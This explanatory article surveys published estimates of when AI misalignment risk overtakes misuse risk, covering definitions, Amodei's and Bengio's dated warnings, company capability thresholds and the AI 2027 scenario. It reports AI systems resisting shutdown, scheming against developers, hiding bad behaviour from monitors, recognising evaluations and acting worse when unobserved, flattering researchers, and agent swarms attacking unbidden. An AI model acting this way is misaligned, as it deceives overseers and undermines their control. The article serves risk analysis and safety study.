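# Published estimates of when AI misalignment risk overtakes misuse risk

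## What it means for misalignment risk to overtake misuse risk

People who study catastrophic AI risks usually sort them by whose intention lies behind the harm. In misuse, a person deliberately uses an AI system to do damage, as when a terrorist gets a chatbot's help making a pathogen. In misalignment, the AI system itself acts against what its developer intended. The extreme case is AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over the world against human wishes.

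A common view is that catastrophic misuse will become possible first, because malicious people already exist and lack only a capable enough tool, and that misalignment will become the larger danger later, once AI systems can act on their own over long periods. The crossover is the date, or the level of AI capability, at which misalignment risk becomes the larger of the two. Almost nobody has published an estimate of it. The available sources are warnings that give dates, company safety policies, scenarios and surveys, and anyone inferring a crossover from them has to decide what counts as misuse and what "larger" means.

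### The definitions

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives workable definitions of misuse and misalignment. The paper describes how the AI company Google DeepMind hopes to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches skilled people across most non-physical tasks. It defines misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. Its example is a hacker who gets an AI system's help in attacking critical infrastructure. Misalignment occurs when the AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, for instance by giving confident answers that it knows are wrong but that human checkers don't catch.

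Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" in a weak sense that doesn't require consciousness. They call behaviour misaligned if it causes harm for an "intrinsic reason" that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is any factor present in the system or its training that the system could in principle predict. It is enough that researchers could train a probe to detect the factor in the model's internal activity, even if the model can't put it into words. Harm that depends on an outside fact is instead a mistake, such as when an AI tells a joke about death to a user who is at a funeral and nobody has told the AI about the funeral.

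This makes misalignment a broad category that includes loan software biased against minority applicants and chatbots that flatter their users, as well as a system that schemes to disempower humanity. Misuse also includes lesser harms, and Shah and colleagues mention political deepfakes and impersonation in scam calls. Lesser harms of both kinds already happen, but the crossover concerns catastrophes, so counting incidents would help little in estimating it. Shah and colleagues limit themselves to "severe harm", meaning incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity, and deliberately leave the exact threshold open. A self-driving car crash falls below it, human extinction lies above it, and society has to judge the cases in between. Two forecasters who expect the same events could therefore disagree about the crossover because they use different thresholds.

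Some catastrophes would also belong to both categories. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights, the trained model's numerical parameters. They say their risk areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive, and they suggest combining the safeguards for each. That works for engineering, but a forecaster comparing the two probabilities has to decide whether to count such an event as misuse, misalignment, both, or a third category. If it counts as both, the two figures no longer add up to the total risk.

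### Ngo's case for dropping the distinction

Richard Ngo, drawing on research done at OpenAI, argues in *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2024) for dropping the two categories altogether. AI systems are mostly tools at present, Ngo reasons, but as they become agents, misusing one will consist of telling it to do something autonomously. From then on, events will look much as they would if the AI had acted unprompted. Only the first step differs, and Ngo doubts that threats should be divided on that basis.

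Part of the argument is that companies can use much of the same technical apparatus against both risks. They monitor what their AI does to guard against misalignment, and what users do with it to guard against misuse. A deceptively aligned model, one that behaves well until it sees a chance to pursue other goals, poses nearly the same detection problem as a model in which somebody has planted a backdoor. In both cases, some set of inputs makes the behaviour change radically. Ngo also compares secret messages between AI systems to jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a model drops its safeguards. Both involve an input that leads an AI to do something bad, though a human usually writes the jailbreak.

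Ngo also finds the categories too coarse to be useful for policy. People usually discuss AI-assisted bioweapons as a problem of terrorists using open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Yet states have probably built most of the worst bioweapons. If the threat is a state, the policy conclusion about open models might reverse, because the state will have its AI regardless and open models could help the defenders. The threat from misalignment also depends on the setting. A rogue AI on a server in the Bahamas is a different threat from one deployed throughout a major military. Ngo would replace both categories with the "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs that tries to grab power illegitimately. In Ngo's view, it is usually unnecessary to know whether the humans or the AIs are in charge.

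If Ngo is right, misuse and misalignment are a single risk, from misaligned coalitions, so one cannot overtake the other. Forecasts of a crossover would also be hard to score, because after a catastrophe it might be impossible to establish who had been in charge. The comparison would be much less useful too. People want to know when misalignment becomes the bigger danger partly so that they can shift effort towards it, but Ngo argues that much of the work against misuse and misalignment is the same. One could still compare small-scale coalitions with large-scale ones, and so ask whether to worry more about AI spreading too widely or about too few people controlling it.

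Shah and colleagues keep the distinction because bad human actors and bad AI actors call for different safeguards. Vetting customers, for example, does not protect against a misaligned model. Their programme partly supports Ngo's view, though, because it tests defences against a misaligned model by extending the mock attacks already used to test defences against malicious users.

Forecasters have a better reason to keep the distinction, and it comes from the step that Ngo sets aside. How often attempts occur depends on who wants to make them. Malicious people will be around in every year of any forecast, but AI systems with harmful long-term goals may never exist. Shah and colleagues rate the pathway by which training might produce such goals as "very unlikely to plausible". These two causes can grow at very different speeds, even if the resulting disasters unfold in similar ways. The objection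 is probably strongest for estimates about later years, when most AI systems would be agents and mixed cases would be common.

Katja Grace made a related complaint four years before Ngo, in *Misalignment and misuse* (2020). The labels misuse, misalignment and accident depend on who wanted the bad outcome, and Grace found them less helpful for thinking about specific scenarios. For example, it is hard to say who wanted the damage in a scenario Grace considers likely, where AI gives a set of people what they want at the expense of future or distant resources that they do not own or do not care about.

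### Whether a seizure of power counts as misuse

The largest problem in classifying risks as misuse or misalignment is a takeover by people using AI. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) assesses the risk that one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize control of a state. Rulers today need soldiers and officials to cooperate, but AI systems loyal to one person could replace them. Forethought considers leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely to attempt such a coup.

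DeepMind's definitions (Shah et al.) don't seem to cover a power grab by the developer itself. A general who uses a company's model to stage a coup against the company's wishes commits misuse. If the head of the company orders the coup, the harm no longer goes against the developer's intent, so it is not misuse, and an AI that obeys the order is not misaligned either. The definitions also include a category called structural risks, but it is limited to harms that no human or AI intends, which excludes a deliberate coup.

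Other authors classify such a seizure in different ways. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, counts it as misuse in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). His list of five kinds of risk, which the commentator thezvi quotes in full in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, includes "misuse for seizing power", by a dictator or a rogue corporate actor, and "misuse for destruction", by terrorists and the like. AI with hostile goals falls under a separate item, "autonomy risks". Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) instead treats concentration of power among a few humans as a separate category from catastrophic misuse and catastrophic misalignment.

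This matters for the crossover because, as thezvi notes in passing, if an AI could take over, then whoever controls that AI could too. The worst form of human misuse would then become possible at about the same level of capability as AI takeover. Under Amodei's classification, misuse risk therefore increases greatly just when misalignment risk is growing, and the crossover moves later or disappears. Under the Windows on Theory classification, misuse consists mainly of cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, so misalignment has less to overtake. Progress on alignment does not remove the risk of human takeover, since Forethought points out that well-aligned AI could be loyal to a few people instead of to the public. Forethought also describes another mixed case, in which plotters unwittingly stage a coup with deceptively misaligned AI, hold power for a while and then lose it to the AI.

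### Calendar time and capability

Once the categories are fixed, the risks can be plotted against either calendar time or AI capability. A risk profile describes how the size of one risk changes along either scale. Some authors use years, while others use capability levels such as Amodei's "powerful AI", which he describes as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and running as millions of copies.

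If someone judges that misalignment becomes the larger risk once powerful AI exists, a reader needs a timeline to put a date on the crossover. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a named level of capability, and timelines differ a great deal. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one or two years away, or considerably further. In reply, thezvi put the chance of its arrival by the end of 2027 below 10%. The two could agree about how dangerous powerful AI is and still expect the crossover in different years. Conversely, a reader can't link a warning about 2030 to a level of capability unless its author explains what AI will be able to do in 2030.

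A timeline can also stretch or compress parts of the picture, because AI may spend more time at some capability levels than at others. Shah and colleagues plan for capabilities to grow fairly smoothly relative to inputs such as computing power and research effort, but they set no limit on growth per year, since AI that automates research could speed it up sharply. A risk that rises gradually with capability could therefore rise almost all at once in calendar time. Malicious people would have five years of opportunities if AI stayed that long at a level where misuse is easy and takeover is out of reach, but very few if it passed through that level in three months.

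Treating capability as a single scale is a simplification, because different severe harms depend on different abilities. Shah and colleagues note this when they decline to name one level at which all the risks emerge. An AI might be excellent at biology but poor at long-range planning, and a single scale would not capture that difference.

### Four measures of the larger risk

Even when people agree on the categories and the axis, a claim that one risk is "larger" or "earlier" could mean at least four things. The figures below are invented to show the difference. They assume that a misuse catastrophe kills 10 million people and a misalignment catastrophe kills 8 billion, about everyone alive.

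| Year | Annual risk, misuse | Annual risk, misalignment | Cumulative risk, misuse | Cumulative risk, misalignment | Expected deaths, misuse | Expected deaths, misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.01% | 0.50% | 0.01% | 50,000 | 800,000 |
| 2 | 0.8% | 0.1% | 1.30% | 0.11% | 80,000 | 8 million |
| 3 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 2.28% | 0.71% | 100,000 | 48 million |
| 4 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 3.26% | 2.20% | 100,000 | 120 million |
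| 5 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 4.23% | 5.13% | 100,000 | 240 million |

Onset is the point at which a risk first reaches a chosen minimum, here 0.5% a year. Misuse risk has reached it by year 1. Misalignment risk passes it in year 3, at 0.6%, when misuse risk is still larger at 1.0%. AI developers use a similar idea when they set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require stronger safeguards. For misuse, Shah and colleagues place the threshold where access to a model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm compared with existing tools. Crossing it shows that a danger has begun, but not how that danger compares with others.

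Annual risk is the probability that a catastrophe happens in a given year. Misalignment overtakes misuse on this measure in year 4, when misalignment risk is 1.5% and misuse risk is 1.0%.

Cumulative risk is the probability that the catastrophe has happened by a given date. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the annual risks, each conditional on no such catastrophe so far, the cumulative risk after n years is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). With numbers this small, plain addition gives nearly the same answer: 4.3% for misuse and 5.21% for misalignment after five years. The crossover now comes in year 5, a year later than on annual risk, because misuse built up a lead in the early years. (The formula treats the two catastrophes separately. In reality, a misalignment catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to misuse anything.)

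Severity-weighted risk is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, and using it changes the order of the two risks. In year 1, expected deaths are 50,000 for misuse (0.5% of 10 million) and 800,000 for misalignment (0.01% of 8 billion). Misalignment risk is therefore sixteen times as large from the start, two years before its onset.

That result depends on the assumed death tolls. Misuse is fifty times as probable as misalignment in year 1, so misalignment is the larger risk that year only if its catastrophe is more than fifty times as deadly. With a higher misuse toll of 500 million, misalignment overtakes misuse in year 2. If misuse could also kill everyone, weighting by deaths makes no difference and the crossover returns to year 4. Amodei draws a similar contrast between biological weapons that could threaten millions and autonomous misbehaviour that in extreme cases could threaten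 humanity, but he gives no probabilities from which to calculate a crossover.

A forecaster should also state whether the figures describe the risk if nobody takes special measures or the risk that remains after safeguards. Good safeguards against one danger and poor ones against the other could change which risk ranks higher on any of the four measures.

Most published statements about timing are much less detailed than the table. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that frontier models already pose real risks to cybersecurity, that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious autonomy risks "may not be far behind". This gives the order in which the risks begin, but not their sizes. It would be true in the invented example, where misalignment overtakes misuse on annual risk one year after its onset. It would also be true if misalignment risk stayed at 0.6% from year 3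 onwards and so never overtook misuse on annual or cumulative risk. The Windows on Theory essay predicts that misalignment will either grow or shrink as AI systems help to build their successors, and is optimistic that developers can make it shrink. The claim that misuse comes first is compatible with both outcomes, so it does not imply any particular crossover.

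## Dated warnings and capability thresholds from AI developers

In testimony and essays, leaders of AI companies have given rough dates for some dangers, and the companies' safety policies list the abilities that would make them strengthen their safeguards. None of these statements includes a date when misalignment risk overtakes misuse risk. However, between 2023 and 2026, Dario Amodei went from giving no date for misalignment to warning of one serious form of it within a year.

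### Testimony to the US Senate in July 2023

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) sorted AI risks by how soon they would arrive. Short-term risks, such as bias and misinformation, were already present or about to be. Medium-term risks would come in two to three years, between July 2025 and July 2026. By then AI might be good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse it for large-scale destruction, particularly in biology. Amodei gave no date for the long-term risks, which would come as AI became more autonomous and at the extreme included an AI that threatens humanity as a whole.

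Amodei based the figure of two to three years on a study and an extrapolation. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts testing whether AI could fill in the difficult steps of biological weapons production, which need specialist knowledge not found on Google or in textbooks. The systems of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei then assumed that progress would continue. He told the senators that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, that chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and that the efficiency of training algorithms was doubling every year. Together, these rates multiply to growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year, or about 30 to 8,000 times over the forecast period. That range is too wide to show when a model will master a particular laboratory step, so the date was a judgement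 about how long AI would take to get from some of the steps to all of them.

The warning also concerned unmitigated risk. Amodei said there was a substantial risk that AI would fill in all the missing pieces if developers did not put guardrails in place. He expected more people to become technically able to carry out a large biological attack, which is a weaker claim than expecting an attack.

Amodei concentrated on the medium term because, he told the committee, it posed the most "alarming combination of imminence and severity", according to Bloomberg News' *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023). In his written testimony, he called the long-term risks "at least potentially real" but too abstract and distant for policymakers to tackle directly, and suggested that work on nearer dangers could serve as practice. He was ranking the risks by which one senators should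 deal with first, without estimating how large each would eventually become. The long-term group covered misuse as well as misalignment, since Amodei noted that people could also misuse highly autonomous systems.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, testified at the same hearing. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he wrote that he had previously expected human-level AI in anything from a few decades to a century, but now thought it plausible within a few years to a couple of decades. He called the intentional use of AI to cause harm "already a possibility with present systems" and said better algorithms would make it worse. He wrote that loss of control could emerge "in as little as a few years".

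Bengio explained that an AI given a goal might conclude that it can't achieve the goal if people switch it off, which would give it a reason to resist. A person could also deliberately give an AI the goal of surviving, in which case the outcome would be partly due to misuse.

Both witnesses expected misuse risk to arrive before misalignment risk. The gap between the two looks narrower in Bengio's testimony, but the dates are hard to compare because Bengio's "as little as a few years" is the early end of a range, while Amodei's two to three years was closer to a best guess. Bengio also traced both risks to the fact that an AI's goals are separate from its abilities. A bad actor can give a capable system a harmful goal, and a well-meaning user can give it one that fails to capture what the user wanted. More capable AI makes both problems more dangerous, but this explanation doesn't imply that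 one risk must grow faster than the other.

Anthropic was even less specific about timing later that year. In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told senators that its new safety policy covered both deliberate misuse and AI that causes destruction by acting autonomously against its designers' intent (Kaplan, 2023). He did not estimate when either risk would arise, but he wrote that many of Anthropic's most serious safety concerns might arise only with near-human-level systems, and that the models of December 2023 posed no imminent concern.

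### Amodei's essays of 2026

Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, halfway through the period he had named in 2023. He reported that by mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements showed language models perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons. He thought models were approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could guide someone with a science degree in another field through the whole process of producing a weapon.

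He argues that this is dangerous because few people now have both the ability and the motive to attack. A person able to release a plague today is probably a highly trained biologist with a career to lose, and such people rarely want to commit mass murder. The people who do want to usually lack the skill and discipline. An AI that patiently guides an unskilled person through each step would remove that protection.

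Amodei thinks the best objection is that few malicious people would actually use the ability. The work might take months, the attacker might catch the disease, and it is hard to aim a pathogen at chosen victims. He accepts part of this and would bet against an attack happening as soon as it becomes widely possible. But he sees a serious risk of a major attack when the chances are added up across millions of people and a few years. That total depends on how long AI stays at a level where misuse is easy.

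The same essay links the danger from misaligned AI to a level of capability. Training may leave hidden flaws in a model's behaviour, and Amodei thinks they are particularly likely to matter when AI becomes more powerful than humans. After that point, an AI can do many more things, including hiding its actions. He rejects the idea that misalignment is inevitable, or even probable, from first principles. His rough date for powerful AI implies when he thinks the danger might begin, but not when it would exceed the danger from misuse. He worries "likely substantially more" about governments and other large actors using AI to seize power than about small groups using it for destruction, and the risk from those large actors would grow alongside the risk from misalignment.

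In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which followed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, Amodei put cyberattacks first, biology second and autonomy third. In 2023 he had concentrated on biology and mentioned cyberattacks as one of several possible misuses. The new order reflects when the dangers appeared and has little to do with their size, since he had written in a January essay that cyberattacks were much less likely than biological attacks to kill people. The two essays are a little hard to reconcile on biology. In January he called it "currently the most serious vector of attack" and wrote that models might already be giving substantial help. In the later essay he wrote that biological risks "may soon follow". Both can be true if he had a higher level of risk in mind the second time, but he doesn't state that level.

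Amodei (2026) put a date on a danger from misalignment in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September. He was alarmed that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He worried that within 6 to 12 months (between March and September 2027), a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars and would keep growing if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

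| Statement | Misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, July 2023 | Large-scale biological misuse in 2–3 years | Long-term, no date |
| Bengio, July 2023 | Already possible, and growing | Loss of control "in as little as a few years" |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Biology the most serious form of attack, with models close to guiding a non-specialist | Depends on powerful AI, perhaps 1–2 years away |
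| Amodei, later in 2026 | Cyber risk present, biological risk "may soon follow" | "May not be far behind" |
| Amodei, September 2026 | No new date | A swarm able to take over the internet in 6–12 months |

The order has stayed the same, with misuse beginning first, but the dates have changed. In 2023, Amodei expected misuse in a few years and misalignment at some unspecified later time. By September 2026, he treated some misuse as a present danger and thought a misalignment disaster could become possible within a year. It is impossible to calculate how far his misalignment date moved, because in 2023 he only called the danger long-term, which could have included 2027.

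In his September warning, Amodei described what a swarm could do if its capabilities grew and its misalignment stayed about the same. He gave no probability that such a swarm would exist. An internet takeover causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage would be a catastrophe by many standards, but it is far less severe than the permanent loss of human control he discussed in 2023. His date for misalignment risk moved closer partly because it refers to this smaller disaster.

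In November, Amodei (2026) explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* why he rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of the dice with a set probability of disaster. Whether people can misuse a model to build a weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and tests. Loss of control depends on how carefully the developer trains the model, how well researchers can see inside it, and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong. If that is correct, anyone forecasting when misalignment risk will overtake misuse risk has to predict how companies and governments will behave as well as what AI will be able to do.

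### The risk that AI leaders name in private

Other AI leaders seem to share Amodei's concern about biology. In July 2026 the news site Axios reported in its *Behind the Curtain* column that it asks almost every AI leader in private which risk worries them most, and that almost all of them name a killer pathogen that spreads too silently, widely and quickly to stop. They fear that a malicious person, perhaps backed by a state, will use an AI model to find genetic changes that make a known pathogen more transmissible or harder to treat. A month earlier, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were among those who signed a public letter warning of AI-derived bioweapons.

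The Axios column is decent evidence that people who run AI companies ranked misuse above misalignment in mid-2026, at least among their immediate worries, but it is a weak measurement. Axios did not say how many people it had asked, and "worries you most" could mean the most likely disaster, the deadliest, or the one society is least prepared for. The columnists called the pathogen scenario plausible but not likely. Someone could name it as their top worry in 2026 and still expect misalignment to be the larger danger by 2030. The column also appeared two months before Amodei's warning about a misaligned swarm, so it may not show how he or others would have answered that autumn.

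### Google DeepMind's planning assumptions

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind plan for "Exceptional AGI", the fourth level on a published scale of AI ability. A system at this level performs at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The researchers are highly uncertain about when powerful AI will arrive, but find it plausible that developers will build it by 2030.

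Shah and colleagues use "plausible" to set a planning deadline and give no probability. Because time may be short, they want a plan the company could put into effect at any moment. They therefore favour safeguards that fit today's training methods over ones that have stronger theoretical guarantees but might not be ready in time.

The acceleration that Shah and colleagues allow for could feed on itself, with automated research producing more numerous and more efficient AI systems to do further research. Developers would then have very little calendar time to notice and respond to new problems, and might need AI to do some of the safety work. Shah and colleagues also assume continuity, meaning that capabilities grow smoothly relative to inputs. This makes it possible to plan even under those conditions, because researchers can test their defences on current systems and find mistaken assumptions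 as capabilities improve. If AI jumped in a single step from today's chatbots to a system that made all human work obsolete, Shah and colleagues think they would very likely have missed some major problem.

Shah and colleagues also assume that no fundamental barrier would stop AI at human level. This is a reason to expect misalignment risk to grow, because a system becomes harder to supervise as its abilities further exceed those of its supervisors, whereas malicious users don't become harder to understand in the same way. But Shah and colleagues don't conclude that misalignment will overtake misuse, and they expect AI systems to help with supervision.

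The researchers' method for dealing with misuse begins with threat modelling, which means working out who might attack, what the attacker would do with an AI system and which abilities the system would need. They then write test tasks that stand in for those abilities and choose a score that corresponds to the capability threshold. If a model scores below it, the company can argue that the model is unable to help cause severe harm. The researchers suggest forecasting when models will reach a threshold so that safeguards are ready in time.

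A model that reaches the threshold needs protection. Developers can train it to refuse harmful requests, monitor how people use it, limit access to vetted customers and guard its weights against theft. Testers then try to get past these defences. Because real attackers may put in more effort than a company's own staff, the testers get advantages such as full knowledge of how the defences work. These tests can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, but Shah and colleagues acknowledge that relating this difficulty to the overall risk requires more research. Even for misuse, which companies have more experience of testing, researchers cannot yet convert the results into the annual probability that a crossover estimate needs.

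Shah and colleagues propose two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train a model that does not pursue harmful goals. Researchers try to improve the feedback a model receives in training, using AI to help people judge work they could not assess alone, and look for situations where the model most needs that feedback. The second is for when this training fails. The company treats its own AI like an untrusted employee, restricting what it can access and monitoring what it does. They warn against training the model on the monitor's outputs, because the model might learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it. They expect monitoring to get better as AI improves, which could offset some of the growing danger.

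Shah and colleagues leave to future work any new risks from superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and the problem of an AI's goals drifting over time. They concentrate on risks for which they can foresee how the necessary abilities would arise, and argue that continuous progress in AI lets them address the rest later. Their paper therefore covers the period in which both misuse and misalignment may become serious, but not the later one in which AI takeover would be easiest. The equal attention they give the two risks is not an estimate that the risks are equally large or will stay so.

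### Capability thresholds and their declared status

Companies' safety policies are more specific about what would count as dangerous. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July includes the thresholds below.

| Threshold | What AI would have to do | Status according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain, and use, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Treated as reached by Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), with safeguards in place since Claude Opus 4 in 2025 |
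| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Let a well-funded team develop and release a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 or worse, without one of the few specialists it would otherwise need | Not reached by Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Have enough access, autonomy and capacity for subterfuge that it could plausibly carry out sabotage which raises the odds of a later global catastrophe | The company assesses the risk in regular reports and argued in August 2026 that expected harm from known misalignment was low |
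| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Reached, on the basis of expected progress (November 2026) |

The first status comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document that accompanied the model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), thezvi agreed with Anthropic's judgement on the second but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand. Creating the pathogen that AI leaders told Axios they feared most would require abilities close to those in the novel-weapons threshold. What they feared most in July was therefore something Anthropic still considered beyond its newest model's abilities in November.

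OpenAI and Google DeepMind organise their policies similarly. The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. That July, as a precaution, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having reached the "High" level for biology. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation. Amodei also proposed mandatory industry-wide tests of cyber capabilities, alongside tests for biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

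Anthropic's threshold for automated research is based on a doubling of the pace of progress, meaning that AI capabilities improve as much in one year as they otherwise would in two. Doubling each researcher's output would not be enough, because that doesn't necessarily double the pace of progress. AI must also plausibly account for much of the speed-up, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic can declare the threshold met if it observes or expects such a doubling.

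In February 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it wanted. On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company judged that the model did not meet the current threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner notes that both November statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where Anthropic's research is heading.

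### Why the order of the thresholds reveals little about relative risk

These declarations are not good evidence for whether misuse or misalignment risk comes first. Anthropic introduced safeguards against basic biological misuse in 2025 and declared the automated research threshold reached in November 2026, which seems to fit the view that misuse comes first and misalignment later. But the threshold for novel weapons had still not been reached by then, so the same list could support the claim that a danger linked to loss of control arrived before the worst kind of biological misuse.

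Capability thresholds are not tied to a probability of catastrophe. The remaining risk can even fall when a company declares that a model has reached one, if the new safeguards reduce risk more than the new capability increases it. Companies also tend to act early, so the date of a safeguard partly reflects how cautious the company is. Amodei wrote that Anthropic introduced its filter against bioweapon-related outputs when tests showed its models "starting to get close" to the level at which they might pose a risk.

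Anthropic also sets a lower bar for misalignment, where sabotage by the AI need only be plausible, than for known types of weapon, where AI must significantly help people. Anthropic accepts that its first safety argument at the misalignment threshold may be simple and rely heavily on what its models cannot do. If the company had required sabotage to be likely, models would reach the threshold later, perhaps much later, but the actual danger would be the same.

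The misalignment threshold also depends on how people use AI, because it applies to systems that organisations rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Anthropic expects it to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could influence how developers train its successors or assess their safety. A company could therefore cross this threshold by giving an existing model more responsibility, even if the model's abilities had not improved. Biological thresholds depend on what a model could help someone do, so the two kinds of threshold cannot be measured on the same capability scale.

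Automated research is also a poor proxy for misalignment risk. Anthropic includes it partly because faster AI progress could make all the other threats grow very quickly. The safeguards it recommends at this level address attackers backed by leading states, malicious employees including the chief executive, and models with dangerous goals. Reaching the threshold is a reason to expect both misuse and misalignment risks to grow faster, but it doesn't show which will grow more.

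Thresholds for misalignment are newer and less precise than those for misuse. Anthropic's first policy covered harmful autonomous action, as Kaplan told the Senate forum, but as late as February 2026 the company required a detailed case about misalignment only once a model crossed the threshold for AI research. The July version gives misalignment its own threshold. Google DeepMind published the first version of its framework in May 2024 and added a section on deceptively aligned models in February 2025. OpenAI's 2025 framework placed related behaviour, such as a model hiding its abilities or undermining safeguards, in a separate group of research categories that did not yet have thresholds. A company may therefore declare a misuse threshold reached before a misalignment one simply because it has spent years defining misuse risks and only months defining misalignment risks.

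The difference in precision exists because misalignment is harder to test for. Developers can test whether a model gives useful answers about biology and compare its help with what people could find elsewhere. A test for misalignment has to reveal what a model would do when it believes nobody is checking, and a model that recognises the test may behave well for that reason. Amodei reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's alignment evaluations as tests. When researchers altered another model's internal state to make it believe it was not being evaluated, its behaviour became more misaligned.

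Even the better-defined thresholds keep changing. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes and split its AI research threshold in two. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, clarified the research threshold in April and revised the one for novel weapons in May. The dates on which models reached different thresholds may therefore reflect definitions from different years. Amodei has also said that, in Anthropic's experience, requirements on a fixed list that turn out to matter little can take up nearly all of the compliance effort, while some of the largest risks are ones its writers did not anticipate.

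Each declaration also covers only one company. Anthropic stresses that the overall danger depends on every developer and that those with the weakest protections could set the pace. Misuse risk may depend less on when the most careful company reaches a threshold than on when a comparable open-weight model becomes available without that company's safeguards. Amodei warned in 2023 that attackers might repurpose open models or steal a company's system.

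Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, goes beyond thresholds and judges how likely harm is, which brings it closer to what a comparison would need. Anthropic argues that the models covered are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it has failed to detect. If they did, the company thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm. It also lists reasons it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and that their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly with scale. But "very unlikely" could mean 5% to one reader and 0.1% to another. With a 1% annual risk of a biological catastrophe, that difference could decide which danger is larger.

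## AI 2027 and the scenarios written in reply to it

Safety policies list dangerous abilities but not when AI will have them. A scenario forecast, which is a dated story of how AI development might go, has to include those dates. The best-known example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds a series of models, from Agent-0 in 2025 to Agent-5 in late 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and co-author Eli Lifland is a leading competitive forecaster. The group ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people.

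AI 2027 splits into two endings in October 2027, when a committee must decide whether to keep using a model that may be working against the company. In the "race" ending, the committee votes to keep using it, and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, humans stay in control.

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues describe one path as their best guess and give no probability for either kind of catastrophe. A story of the most likely path will normally leave out an event with a 30% chance. The lack of a terrorist attack in the scenario is therefore weak evidence that they thought one was unlikely, although Kokotajlo later gave reasons for not expecting one.

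### Both risks, model by model

In the table below, the AI R&D multiplier is how many times faster OpenBrain improves its algorithms than it would without AI help.

| Model | What people could do with it | Its own behaviour | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1, late 2025 | Get substantial help in designing bioweapons | Flatters researchers and hides failures in a few staged tests | 1.5x, later 2x |
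| Agent-2, January 2027 | Hack nearly as well as the best humans, with thousands of copies | Mostly aligned, but might survive and replicate if it escaped | 3x |
| Agent-3, March 2027 | Guide amateurs through designing a bioweapon (tested on a cheaper version in July) | Misaligned, but not scheming | 4x, rising to 25x by August |
| Agent-4, September 2027 | Make even more dangerous bioweapons | Schemes against OpenBrain | 50x |

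Misuse risk comes first in AI 2027. OpenBrain wants Agent-1 mainly to speed up AI research, but the model also has PhD-level knowledge of every field and can browse the web, so it could help terrorists. The training that teaches it to write code also makes it good at hacking. Kokotajlo and colleagues predict a score of 85% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, which would match a top professional team on tasks that take such teams four hours.

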